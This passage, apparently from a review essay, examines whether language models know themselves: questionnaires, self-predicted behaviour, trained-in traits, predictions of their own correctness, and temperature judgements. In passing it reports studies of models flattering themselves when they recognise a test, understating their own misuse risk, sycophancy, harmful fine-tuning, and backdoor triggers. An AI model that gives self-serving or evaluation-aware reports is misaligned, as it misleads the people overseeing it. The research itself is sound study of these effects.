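The researchers made 30 statistical comparisons per model between wordings and option orders. The scores differed significantly in 29 of them for ChatGPT and in 19 for Llama 2 70B, the most consistent of the four models. When the researchers reversed the lettered options, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items. Because these items range from losing one's temper to fearing many things, such uniform scores don't measure temper or fear.

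Reversing the options does not reveal whether a model tends to agree with any statement, because such a model will choose "very accurate" in both orders, like the second imaginary model. The questionnaire also needs statements worded the opposite way, such as "I am quiet at parties". A model that describes itself as both the life of the party and quiet at parties is probably just agreeing with whatever statement it is given.

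Later work on newer models found steadier answers. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their instruction-trained versions, repeating each question under different system prompts and temperatures. The trained versions varied significantly less on four of the Big Five traits and on self-regulation, a measure of self-control. But a model would also look steady in this test if it had a fixed preference for one option or always repeated the same stock description of an AI assistant.

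### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

A chatbot that calls itself cautious and helpful may be drawing on a generic prior about AI systems. Language models learn from a great deal of text about AI assistants, so they can describe a typical one much as they could describe a typical nurse. The description will often fit because developers train them to be cautious and helpful. *Strangers to Themselves* adds that nothing in the usual training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

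Models also tend to describe themselves in socially desirable ways. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, starting a new conversation for each batch. When they raised the batch size from one question to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, its answers moved in the desirable direction by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations.

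Salecha and colleagues think that the models recognised the personality test and adjusted their answers. Given five of the questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey, while showing it only one question, had about the same effect as showing it five at once. This helps to rule out another explanation, that a model answering 20 questions in one reply just keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

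A tendency to agree accounts for part of the shift. Rewording every item in the opposite direction reduced the shift from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. Paraphrasing, shuffling and changing the temperature did not remove the rest.

GPT-4's parameters were the same throughout, so the two sets of scores cannot both describe its usual behaviour. The one-question scores lay between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the midpoint, and may only show that GPT-4 was non-committal, so they are not necessarily more accurate. Researchers cannot tell from the questionnaire which set is closer to the truth and have to look at GPT-4's behaviour instead.

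Han and colleagues did so with 12 instruction-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether it would change its answer to agree with the user (sycophancy). Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. The researchers used findings about people to predict how each trait should relate to each task. For example, they predicted that higher self-regulation should go with less risk-taking.

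Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the predicted direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen3 235B matched the predicted directions 82 per cent of the time and was the only model clearly above chance. GPT-4o reached 68 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 per cent.

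This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because patterns in human personality need not hold for a language model. Agreeable people tend to give way to others, but a chatbot might be kind and still stick to its answer on a moral dilemma. The analysis also compared runs of the same model under different prompts and temperatures. If instruction training had made the model's self-reports nearly constant, they would show little correlation with its behavior across those runs, even if they were correct on average.

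A second experiment by Han and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They instructed the models to adopt an agreeable persona, then tested whether they could detect the instruction from the questionnaire and from behaviour. Self-reported agreeableness strongly predicted the instruction, with a regression coefficient of about 3.95, where zero means no information. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, and it reached at most 0.32 with other wordings of the persona. A persona for self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no detectable effect on the card task. A sentence in the prompt can therefore change how a model describes its character while barely changing the related behaviour.

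### Asking about a typical assistant

If a model's self-description comes from general beliefs about AI, the model should describe a typical AI assistant in much the same way. *Strangers to Themselves* tests this on nine behavioural evaluations, using six smaller models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). It tests the larger models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each evaluation has many conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and each condition is a school or university subject. The model predicts its own rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

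When models saw only a description of the situation, their self-reports correlated with their behaviour at 0.04, and their answers about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it at 0.16. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlations rose to 0.24 for self-reports and 0.28 for answers about AI agents in general, a difference between the two that could easily be chance. Forecasting each model's behaviour from the average of the other models' predictions about themselves gave a correlation of 0.35. The table shows the results with the test questions visible.

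| Evaluation | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias | .26 | .26 | .29 |
| Sycophancy | .37 | .43 | .43 |
| Misuse under pressure | .06 | .43 | .28 |
| Lying under pressure | .20 | .37 | .17 |
| Agentic policy, test 1 | .11 | −.09 | .24 |
| Agentic policy, test 2 | .22 | .02 | .21 |
| Mean of all nine | .24 | .28 | .35 |

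The last column has an unfair advantage because averaging several predictions removes some of their noise. It is fairer to use one model's answers at a time. These correlated at 0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

A model's general beliefs about AI are hard to distinguish from self-knowledge when all the models behave alike. The researchers estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation on the capability evaluation was specific to one model, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. The figure was as high as 97 per cent on agentic policy, where a model acts on a user's behalf under a set of rules, so self-knowledge would matter most there. On both policy tests, asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour better than asking the general question, by about 0.2. However, the other models' answers about themselves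 predicted the target model's behaviour at least about as well, so the information in the answers was not specific to the model that gave them.

After the researchers statistically removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, the self-predictions made with the test questions still had a small correlation with behaviour (0.12). This may be a trace of self-knowledge, or it may come from a sensible reading of the questions that the other models' behaviour happened not to reflect.

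The larger models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, they scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a margin of error that includes both a modest gain and a modest loss. Showing models their own past results raised the correlation to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same records.

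Naming the model did reliably lower estimates for behaviours where a high rate is harmful. Models put their own rates 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. On misuse, they mostly denied any risk when asked about themselves or any named model, but distinguished safer from riskier situations when asked about agents in general. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, so it deserves some caution, but it fits what Salecha and colleagues found with questionnaires. Asking about agents in general seems better when an evaluator cannot measure a behaviour directly.

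### Traits that developers train in

A model's general beliefs about AI cannot explain a correct self-description that differs from the typical assistant's. Betley and colleagues created such cases in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of their set-ups in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). In the first, fine-tuning teaches a model to prefer gambles, such as a 50 per cent chance of a large reward, to smaller guaranteed rewards. In the second, the model learns to write computer code with security flaws. In the third, it plays a game where it must get the other player to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first.

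None of this training includes self-descriptions, whereas Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers. The experimenters then ask the model about itself in a new conversation, for example whether it prefers risk or safety, or how secure its code is on a scale from 0 to 100. For the game, they ask it to define the word it tries to get the user to say.

Betley and co-workers found that models trained to take gambles described themselves as risky. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to choose the safe option could also report that preference, even though the training examples never labelled either option as risky or safe. Training in both directions is an important control, because the two groups would have given the same answer if fine-tuning merely made models more willing to describe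 themselves, or if every model called itself risky when asked about lotteries.

In Bozoukov and colleagues' version, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B described itself correctly every time in the gambling test. A Qwen2.5 model was correct in 85 per cent of answers about insecure code, and Gemma 2 27B was correct in 66 per cent of answers about one secret word and 56 per cent about the other. Their main tables compare kinds of fine-tuning with each other and give no score for a model without fine-tuning. A further test gives a rough baseline: when they applied the changes learned from gambling to the questions about code, the model called its code insecure only about 20 per cent of the time.

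### One direction for actions and descriptions

These results do not require the model to have examined its own behaviour. Both teams used a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights W alone and adds a small adapter made of two matrices, A and B. An adapted layer turns its input x into

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

where α sets the strength and r, the rank, limits how many directions the change can take. Bozoukov and colleagues reduced the rank to 1 and adapted a single layer. B is then a single column b and A a single row a, so the formula becomes

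h = Wx + α(a·x)b

Because a·x is a single number, this adapter can only push the activations along the direction b, by an amount that varies with the prompt. Yet it produced correct self-descriptions about as often as a much larger adapter did on the gambling and code questions, and slightly less often on the secret words.

Wang and colleagues found that even adapters that can use many directions tend to settle on one. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with a one-layer adapter of rank 64 and recorded what it added to the activations at 40 points in two texts, a training example and an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. The 40 additions nearly all lay along the same line. For a model trained to play safe, the vocabulary words closest to this direction included "cautious", "lowering" and terms for "reduce" in several languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet".

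They then trained a single vector to add to the activations instead of using the adapter. On the gambling task, this worked at least as well as fine-tuning. Bozoukov and colleagues found similar results on the other tasks. A vector trained only to make the fine-tuning answers more likely led Qwen2.5 to call its code insecure in 87 per cent of answers, compared with 85 per cent for the adapter.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents ideas such as risk and uses them in many kinds of output, and that fine-tuning adds the direction for one such idea to the model's activations almost everywhere. The same addition favours the riskier lottery when the model chooses between two, and the word "risk" when someone asks whether it prefers risk or safety.

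This account explains how the self-description arises, but does not show that it is false. The model does take risks, and the same vector causes both the risk-taking and the self-description. This could count as introspection under Comșa and Shanahan's standard, which requires an accurate report with a causal link to the state it describes. Song and colleagues' standard is harder to meet, because anyone who watched the model choose a few lotteries could also describe it as risk-seeking.

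The model's report may also not be about itself in particular. If the vector makes every answer lean towards risk, it may cause the model to describe itself correctly as risk-seeking, but the model would describe anyone else the same way.

### Do descriptions of others shift too?

To find out, experimenters could ask the fine-tuned model about other agents as well: whether a typical AI assistant prefers risk or safety, say, or an accountant, or a different named model. They would ask the same questions before training and compare the shifts:

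D = (self after − self before) − (other after − other before)

Each term is a logit difference, here the score for "risk" minus the score for "safety". Suppose training moves the self-description from −3 to 2, a shift of 5. If the description of a typical assistant also shifts by 5, from −2 to 3, D is 0 and training has pushed both descriptions equally towards risk. If that description stays at −2, D is 5 and the change is specific to the model's self-description.

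Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bozoukov and colleagues report such a comparison. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) use a similar control for vectors added by hand, asking about another model as well as the altered one. Even if D were zero, the self-descriptions would still help someone discover what a model learned in training. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) builds on this idea by training an adapter to turn such directions into readable reports.

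Bozoukov and colleagues' results rule out a very broad version of the constant push. The gambling and code vectors were almost unrelated, and removing one from the other barely changed the self-descriptions. So the training adds something specific to risk in one case and to insecure code in the other, rather than a general readiness to confess or a general belief in being a bad model. But a vector that made the model describe everyone as reckless would also be specific to risk, so the test on other agents is still needed.

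The same question applies to fine-tuning that makes models broadly harmful. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared 15 models, some in their original state, some after harmful fine-tuning and some after further training to undo it. Models that behaved more harmfully also rated themselves as more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79. This is good evidence that the self-ratings followed real changes in behaviour. However, a push towards harmful content would also raise self-ratings, and might raise the models' ratings of others too. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) uses a design that could help separate these explanations, in which each fine-tuned model predicts the harmfulness of its own responses and rates the harmfulness of every other model's.

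A constant push towards a trait should not be enough to produce some accurate self-descriptions. Betley and co-workers also trained models to take risks only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and reported that the models could tell they had such a backdoor. A general tendency towards risk would not tell a model that its behaviour depends on a trigger. When Wang and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 12B, the model learned the conditional behaviour almost perfectly but did worse than the untrained model when asked about it. We would expect this if self-descriptions came from a general tendency, but it is one failure on one model. Wang and colleagues also note that ordinary fine-tuning failed as badly as the single vector, so the result does not distinguish between the two.

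*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* uses a harder test, in which Qwen3 models were trained to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with random preferences over five attributes. One character was Gregor Samsa shopping for a washing machine, with hidden weights for features such as noise and price. In training, the model saw only pairs of machines and the right choice. Later, in a separate conversation, it had to state the weights as numbers. Even before this training, the models' choices and stated weights agreed better than chance, probably because both followed common sense about what people want. Random weights cannot be inferred from such general beliefs. A single shift applied equally to every character also could not produce 100 different sets of weights.

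The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, eventually learned to report its preferences accurately, although nobody had trained it to state weights. Early in training, the preferences implied by its choices correlated 0.82 with the true ones, but its stated weights correlated only 0.25 with its own choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose nearly as well but did not learn to report their preferences accurately.

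The researchers also measured which parts of the adapters mattered for choosing and which for reporting. These parts overlapped more in models that reported accurately (average similarity 0.34) than in those that did not (0.08). This supports the view that accurate reports drew on the same stored preferences as the choices. However, the preferences belonged to characters such as Gregor Samsa, so the model may have learned them as facts about someone else. Outsiders could also learn these preferences, since the researchers recovered the weights behind the model's choices by fitting a simple regression.

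## Question difficulty in predictions of one's own correctness

Researchers can check whether a model knows the answer to a question by asking it once and marking the reply, whereas checking whether it is cautious takes many tests. They can therefore score thousands of predictions about whether a model will get a question right. A model that could reliably tell when it was about to be wrong could decline to answer instead of making something up.

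In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer many trivia questions 30 times each. They then fine-tuned each model to predict, from the question alone, the share of its answers that were correct. They called this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were clearly higher for questions it could answer.

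When the researchers asked this model which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18 per cent. It rose to 78 per cent when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the P(IK) training had used only questions without added context. The increase is sensible, but someone who knew nothing about the model could also see that the article makes the question easier.

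Later researchers often skip the fine-tuning and train a probe on the model's activations at the end of a question to predict whether its answer will be right. As with self-recognition, a probe's success does not show that the model itself can report the information.

### Calibration and discrimination

Predictions like these can be good in two different ways. They are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the results, so that the model gets about 70 per cent of the questions right when it gives itself a 70 per cent chance. They discriminate if questions the model gets right receive higher predictions than questions it gets wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, or AUC for short, with ties counting as half:

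AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the prediction for a random question that the model gets right, and s⁻ is the prediction for a random question that it gets wrong. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and predicts 60 per cent for every question is perfectly calibrated. But its predictions don't distinguish between questions, so every comparison is a tie and its AUC is 50 per cent.

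The table adds three more imaginary predictors. Half of the test questions are easy, and the model gets 90 per cent of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 30 per cent of those right.

| Prediction | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every question | Yes | 50% |
| 90% for the easy kind, 30% for the hard kind | Yes | 81% |
| 45% for the easy kind, 15% for the hard kind | No | 81% |
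| 100% before every right answer, 0% before every wrong one | Yes | 100% |

Halving every predicted probability ruins the calibration but leaves the AUC unchanged, because the predictions stay in the same order. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) applied a predictor trained on exam questions to trivia. Adjusting its probabilities with a small sample of the trivia results cut the average calibration error from 10.5 to 3.1 points, while the AUC stayed at 89.6 per cent.

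Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge, since a model can achieve it by giving its average score as its confidence on every question. A high AUC is better evidence, but the predictor in the second row reaches an AUC of 81 per cent just by sorting questions into two kinds, with no other information about whether the model can answer a particular question.

### What the question gives away

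Some questions are hard for every model, such as those about obscure people or those that need a long calculation. A model that recognises a hard question can predict its own failure without knowing anything about itself. Kadavath and colleagues noted that their models might be learning how hard a question is in general. Their largest model's AUC on trivia was 86.4 per cent, not far above that of a hypothetical predictor that ranks questions only by difficulty.

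Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found several features of questions in standard test sets that help predict whether a model's answer will be marked correct. In Mintaka, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B got 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right, but only 40 per cent of those with a numerical answer. In ParaRel, another factual set, the answer key gives Daniel Bernoulli's field as physics, so a model that says "mathematics" is marked wrong, although he worked in both. A probe can learn that answers to questions about people's fields are often marked wrong because the answer key is incomplete.

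A third set, SelfAware, tests whether models recognise unanswerable questions, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct label is the same for every model, regardless of what the model knows. Seo and colleagues therefore regard this as a test of reading comprehension.

To measure how much such clues help, the researchers trained two classifiers to predict whether Llama would be right. One used Llama's activations, and the other used the output of a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers summarising its meaning. The encoder has almost no factual knowledge and 22.7 million parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion.

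| ParaRel questions | AUC from the small encoder | AUC from Llama's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject areas as in training | 82.6% | 88.8% |
| New subject areas | 57.6% | 70.3% |

In familiar subject areas, the encoder achieved 84 per cent of the Llama probe's lead over chance. In new areas, where the encoder could not rely on knowing which subjects Llama was good at, it achieved 37 per cent. Most of the probe's original lead therefore came from the questions, and much of that part did not carry over to new subjects.

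Seo and colleagues treat the difference between the two columns as the contribution of self-awareness, about 6 points in familiar areas and 13 in new ones. But contributions to AUC need not be additive. A tiny encoder may also miss clues that an 8-billion-parameter model detects easily, so a stronger encoder with no access to Llama might close some of the 13-point gap.

Llama's confidence generalised to new areas better than the probe did. The researchers told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first words. This score had an AUC of 69.2 per cent in familiar areas and 73.1 per cent in new ones. They argue that a single number can hold little information about the topic, so it should mostly reflect what the model knows. That is plausible, but another model's confidence might predict Llama's success just as well.

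### Predictions by other models

A better test of self-knowledge compares the model with another that understands the questions equally well. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. They selected 650 trivia questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right. A averaged 46.3 per cent on its own questions and 40.8 per cent on B's, while B averaged 47.7 per cent on its own and 40.9 per cent on A's.

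General difficulty cannot explain this result, because each model was more confident on a different set. But the researchers had trained each model on its own record of right and wrong answers, and another model trained on A's record might also learn what kinds of question A is good at. The researchers therefore trained both models on both records. B predicted A's results as well as A did (both had an AUC of 86.3 per cent), but A predicted B's results less well than B did (84.6 against 87.2 per cent).

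Xiao and colleagues made similar comparisons on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They fine-tuned pairs of models to predict, from the question alone, whether each model in the pair would answer it correctly. Llama 3 70B predicted its own results with 77.6 per cent accuracy, while Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama's with 78.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that models have little or no special information about their own correctness. These accuracies are less informative than they seem, because Llama got 78.3 per cent of MMLU right overall, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate.

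AUC avoids this base-rate problem. The table's self-prediction column averages the two models' scores for predicting themselves, and the other column averages their scores for predicting each other. Comparing the averages cancels out general differences in how well each model predicts and how easy it is to predict.

| Pair of models | Predicting themselves | Predicting each other | Difference in points |
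|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath's A and B | 86.75% | 85.46% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B | 75.50% | 74.25% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 72.90% | 72.00% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B | 73.75% | 73.25% | 0.5 |

All four differences favour self-prediction, but they are small, are reported without margins of error, and come from only a few pairs. They are consistent with Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that self-prediction has no advantage worth relying on, but they do not rule out a weak signal that is easy to miss.

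The choice of predictor mattered much more. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B predicted Mistral 7B's correctness with an AUC of 84.4 per cent, against 63.3 per cent for Mistral itself. When the fine-tuned predictors were also given the answers, Qwen2.5 72B predicted the correctness of Llama 3 70B's answers better than Llama did (87.5 against 78.8 per cent), probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

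Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on the records of eight models, including its own. It then predicted its own correctness with an AUC of 86.7 per cent, compared with 83.5 per cent after training on its own record alone. This suggests that much of the skill is recognising difficult questions and wrong answers, whichever model is answering. It does not prove that other models' records are as informative as a model's own, because the combined training had about eight times as many examples.

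### Errors that look like knowledge

Information about a model in its own activations may not show whether its answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish two kinds of error. A model may guess that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland because it has nothing to recall about her. It may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training text often mentions the two together, and it recalls that association instead of his birthplace.

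The researchers tested Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model on 12,293 facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model from using the subject's name when it chose the next word, and measured how much its output changed. They classed an error as associated, like the Obama one, if this change was greater than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors. The table shows how well three predictors separated Llama's errors from its correct answers.

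| Predictor | AUC for associated errors | AUC for other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final activations | 69% | 93% |
| Model's probability for its answer | 49% | 86% |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 48% | 87% |

Page views did almost as well as the probe on errors other than associated errors, even though they involve no access to the model. Famous people appear more often in the training text, so their fame indicates whether the model has anything to recall. On associated errors, page views and the model's own probability were useless, and the probe was much weaker. The probe's remaining lead of 21 points over page views might come from self-knowledge, but the activations also contain information that page views lack about what the question asks for, such as a birthplace or a father's name.

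The sorting method partly guarantees this result, because it selects errors that, like correct answers, rely on the subject's name. However, Cheang and colleagues found the same resemblance in parts of the network not used for sorting. They also trained Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. It refused 82 per cent of new questions of the same kind after training on the other errors, but only 33 per cent after training on associated errors.

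These results narrow the claim that models know what they know. The activations mostly indicate whether the model is recalling something about the subject. That is a fact about the model, but the model can recall something and still answer incorrectly.

### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons with other models can hide self-knowledge. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). They trained probes to predict whether each model would answer a question correctly. One probe used that model's own activations (a self-probe), and others used the activations of the other two models as they read the same question. They also trained a probe on an embedding model of similar size, which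 represents the meaning of text but doesn't answer questions.

On the full test sets, the self-probes had no general advantage. On factual questions, they did slightly better than probes on the embedding model, but only Gemma's self-probe did better than probes on the other language models. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness, so its advantage probably came from representing questions well. In mathematics, both kinds of outside probe matched the self-probes.

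The researchers then measured how often two models were both right or both wrong on the same question. On average, this happened on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics problems. An outside probe can use this agreement by detecting whether the peer model will be right and predicting the same for the target, the model under test. Suppose both models are right on 50 of 100 questions, both are wrong on 30, and each is right alone on 10. The table shows how often three imaginary predictors would be correct about the target.

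| What the predictor knows | All 100 questions | The 20 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| The target's result | 100% | 100% |
| The peer's result | 80% | 0% |
| Nothing (coin toss) | 50% | 50% |

Someone who knew all the peer's results could therefore predict the target's with 80 per cent accuracy, without any access to the target. A tie between a self-probe and a peer probe could mean that neither model has self-knowledge, or that both have some and each model's results predict the other's well.

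Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all kinds of question but scored them only on disagreements. These subsets ranged from 805 to 2,320 questions in the factual sets. The self-probe did significantly better than the best outside probe in all nine combinations of target model and factual set. They report a gain of about 5 per cent. In mathematics there was no consistent gain, and on GSM1K the outside probes were often better, though each of those subsets had only 142 to 216 problems.

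The 5 per cent is probably the share of the gap to a perfect score that was closed, which the paper also reports, rather than a gain in AUC points. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as another outside source, the factual gains for the original three models ranged from 1.5 to 3.4 points. These gains closed 3 to 7 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, and seven of the nine were still significant.

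On TriviaQA, Gemma's self-probe beat the outside probe by 3.4 points, which was 6.8 per cent of the gap between the outside probe's score and 100. That gap was therefore about 50 points, so the outside probe scored about 50 per cent and the self-probe about 53. By the same calculation, all nine self-probes scored between about 50 and 57 per cent averaged over layers, and between about 53 and 59 per cent at the best layer. Any self-knowledge these probes found was too weak to predict reliably which of two disagreeing models was right.

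The advantage was close to zero in the early layers, which mostly represent the wording, and grew from roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. This is the pattern one would expect if the advantage came from recalling facts. But much of the signal on the full test sets came from familiar names and topics. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, the self-probes kept between 54 and 75 per cent of their lead over chance on the factual sets.

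### Does choosing disagreements handicap the outsider?

Scoring only disagreements removes the outside probe's advantage, but it may also put the probe at a disadvantage. During training, signs that the peer will be right usually mean that the target will be right too, so the probe learns to treat them as evidence that the target will be right. In a disagreement only one of the two models is right, so the same signs are evidence that the target is wrong. If the probe can predict the peer's result with 55 per cent accuracy on disagreements, using that prediction for the target gives 45 per cent accuracy. A self-probe with no information about the target's correctness would score 50 per cent and appear to have a 5-point advantage.

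Ashuach and colleagues do not fully answer this objection. They say they did not train on disagreements alone because the probe could then learn that the peer's success always means the target's failure, and reverse its prediction. But training on all questions and testing on disagreements is what creates the handicap. They also reply to the separate objection that disagreements are just unusually hard questions. They argue that difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe about equally, whereas the outside probes got much worse and the self-probes kept an advantage, but the handicap would produce the same pattern.

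The mathematics results ease this concern a little. Those tests used disagreements selected in the same way, and the self-probes gained nothing, so the selection does not automatically produce an advantage. It would do so only if the peer's activations contained information, before it answered, about whether it would be correct. A model's activations may contain little such information before a long calculation.

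This also limits how much the handicap can explain. The handicap misleads the outside probe only if the peer has some information about its own success that the target's activations do not contain. Information in Gemma's activations could still make Llama's self-probe look good, so the advantage could be attributed to the wrong model. But on the factual sets, self-probes did better for every pair of models in both directions. Unless chance or small differences between the probes explain this, at least one model in each pair must have information specific to itself, so at least two of the three must have it. The handicap may therefore have exaggerated the effect, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

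The embedding model does not have this handicap, because it has no answers of its own to disagree with the target's. The self-probes' small advantage over it on the full factual sets is some evidence that a question's meaning alone does not determine the result. This advantage is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because for two of the three targets another language model did as well as the self-probe. The embedding model may represent less of the general knowledge needed to judge how hard a question is. Comparing the embedding model with the self-probe on the disagreements alone would be more informative.

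Another way around the problem is to use a third model as the outsider. An experimenter could select the questions on which Llama is right and Gemma is wrong, or the reverse, and predict Llama's results from Qwen's activations. Qwen's result must match either Llama's or Gemma's on each of these questions. If it matches each about half of the time, Qwen's own correctness no longer helps predict Llama's. A self-probe that still beat this outsider would be much better evidence that Llama's activations contain information specific to Llama.

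### When a baseline hides self-knowledge

When two models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, weak self-knowledge is harder to detect than strong self-knowledge. If their results match on 80 per cent of questions, a model that knew all its own results would predict them 20 points more accurately than an outsider that knew all the peer's results, which is an obvious gap. But a self-probe might be only 5 points more accurate than an outside probe on the questions where the models' results differ, and no better elsewhere. Those questions are a fifth of the test, so its overall lead would be 1 point. The differences between self-prediction and prediction by a partner in Xiao and colleagues' and Kadavath and colleagues' results are roughly that size, although accuracy and AUC are different measures.

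If a strong peer predicts a model's correctness as well as the model itself does on a full test set, that is good evidence against strong self-knowledge but poor evidence against a weak form of it. The peer may predict well partly because its activations contain information about its own success, which can stand in for the model's. An embedding model has no such information to use, but it may represent the questions less well, so a test of self-knowledge needs to compare the model with both.

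## Visible text and similar models in tests of self-prediction

Besides asking models whether they will answer a question correctly, researchers have asked them how random their output is, what its second letter will be, and which of two sentences is better English. A model can score well on such a test without privileged access if the answer is visible in text that anyone can read. It may also predict itself well only because it resembles the model it is predicting, in which case a closely related model could do well too.

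### Judging temperature from a sentence

Comșa and Shanahan first asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature. It usually replied that it had no such setting, and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. They then told it that it was a language model and did have a sampling temperature. It correctly answered "relatively low" at a low setting, but again denied having a temperature at a high one. It got both cases right only when they asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its temperature from that sentence, at settings of 0.5 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2.

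Gemini's reports improved when the prompt included more of its own text to judge, as Comșa and Shanahan's account would predict. They state that a model cannot read the setting directly. They offered the case to illustrate their deliberately "lightweight" definition of introspection, so they did not try to measure how often Gemini is right. They also acknowledge that any model could take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier replies. To reduce this problem, they asked for the sentence and the judgement in a single reply. The same model then writes and judges the sentence, but its judgement still relies on text that others can read.

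In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova objects that such a judgement could be about the wrong system. She defends the view that a person who introspects cannot be mistaken about whose mental state it is. A model that infers a temperature from a sentence can make that mistake, because the sentence would support the same conclusion about any system that had produced it. An experimenter could check this by inserting another model's high-temperature sentence into the conversation as if Gemini had written it. If Gemini then reported a high temperature while running at a low one, its report would be about the model that wrote the sentence.

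### Asking for crazy sentences

Song and colleagues varied temperature and style independently. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence, or simply a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). They ran each request three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 sentences per model. After each sentence, the model judged whether its temperature was high or low.

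All four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. The subject mattered less, although three of the four answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The table uses an imaginary judge who pays attention only to style to show why this design is more informative than the original prompt.

| Requested sentence | True temperature | Judge's answer | Correct? |
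|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy | High | HIGH | Yes |
| Crazy | Low | HIGH | No |
| Factual | High | LOW | No |
| Factual | Low | LOW | Yes |

This judge is right half the time, no better than guessing. The same judge could do well with the original prompt, which has no adjective, because the odd sentences then come mostly from high temperatures.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues had each of the four models judge the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, including its own. Neither these judgements nor the writers' original ones were more accurate than guessing, and the writers did no better than other models. A model that could detect its own temperature would have beaten chance, so any access the writers had did not help them, as with Nisbett and Wilson's subjects on liking.

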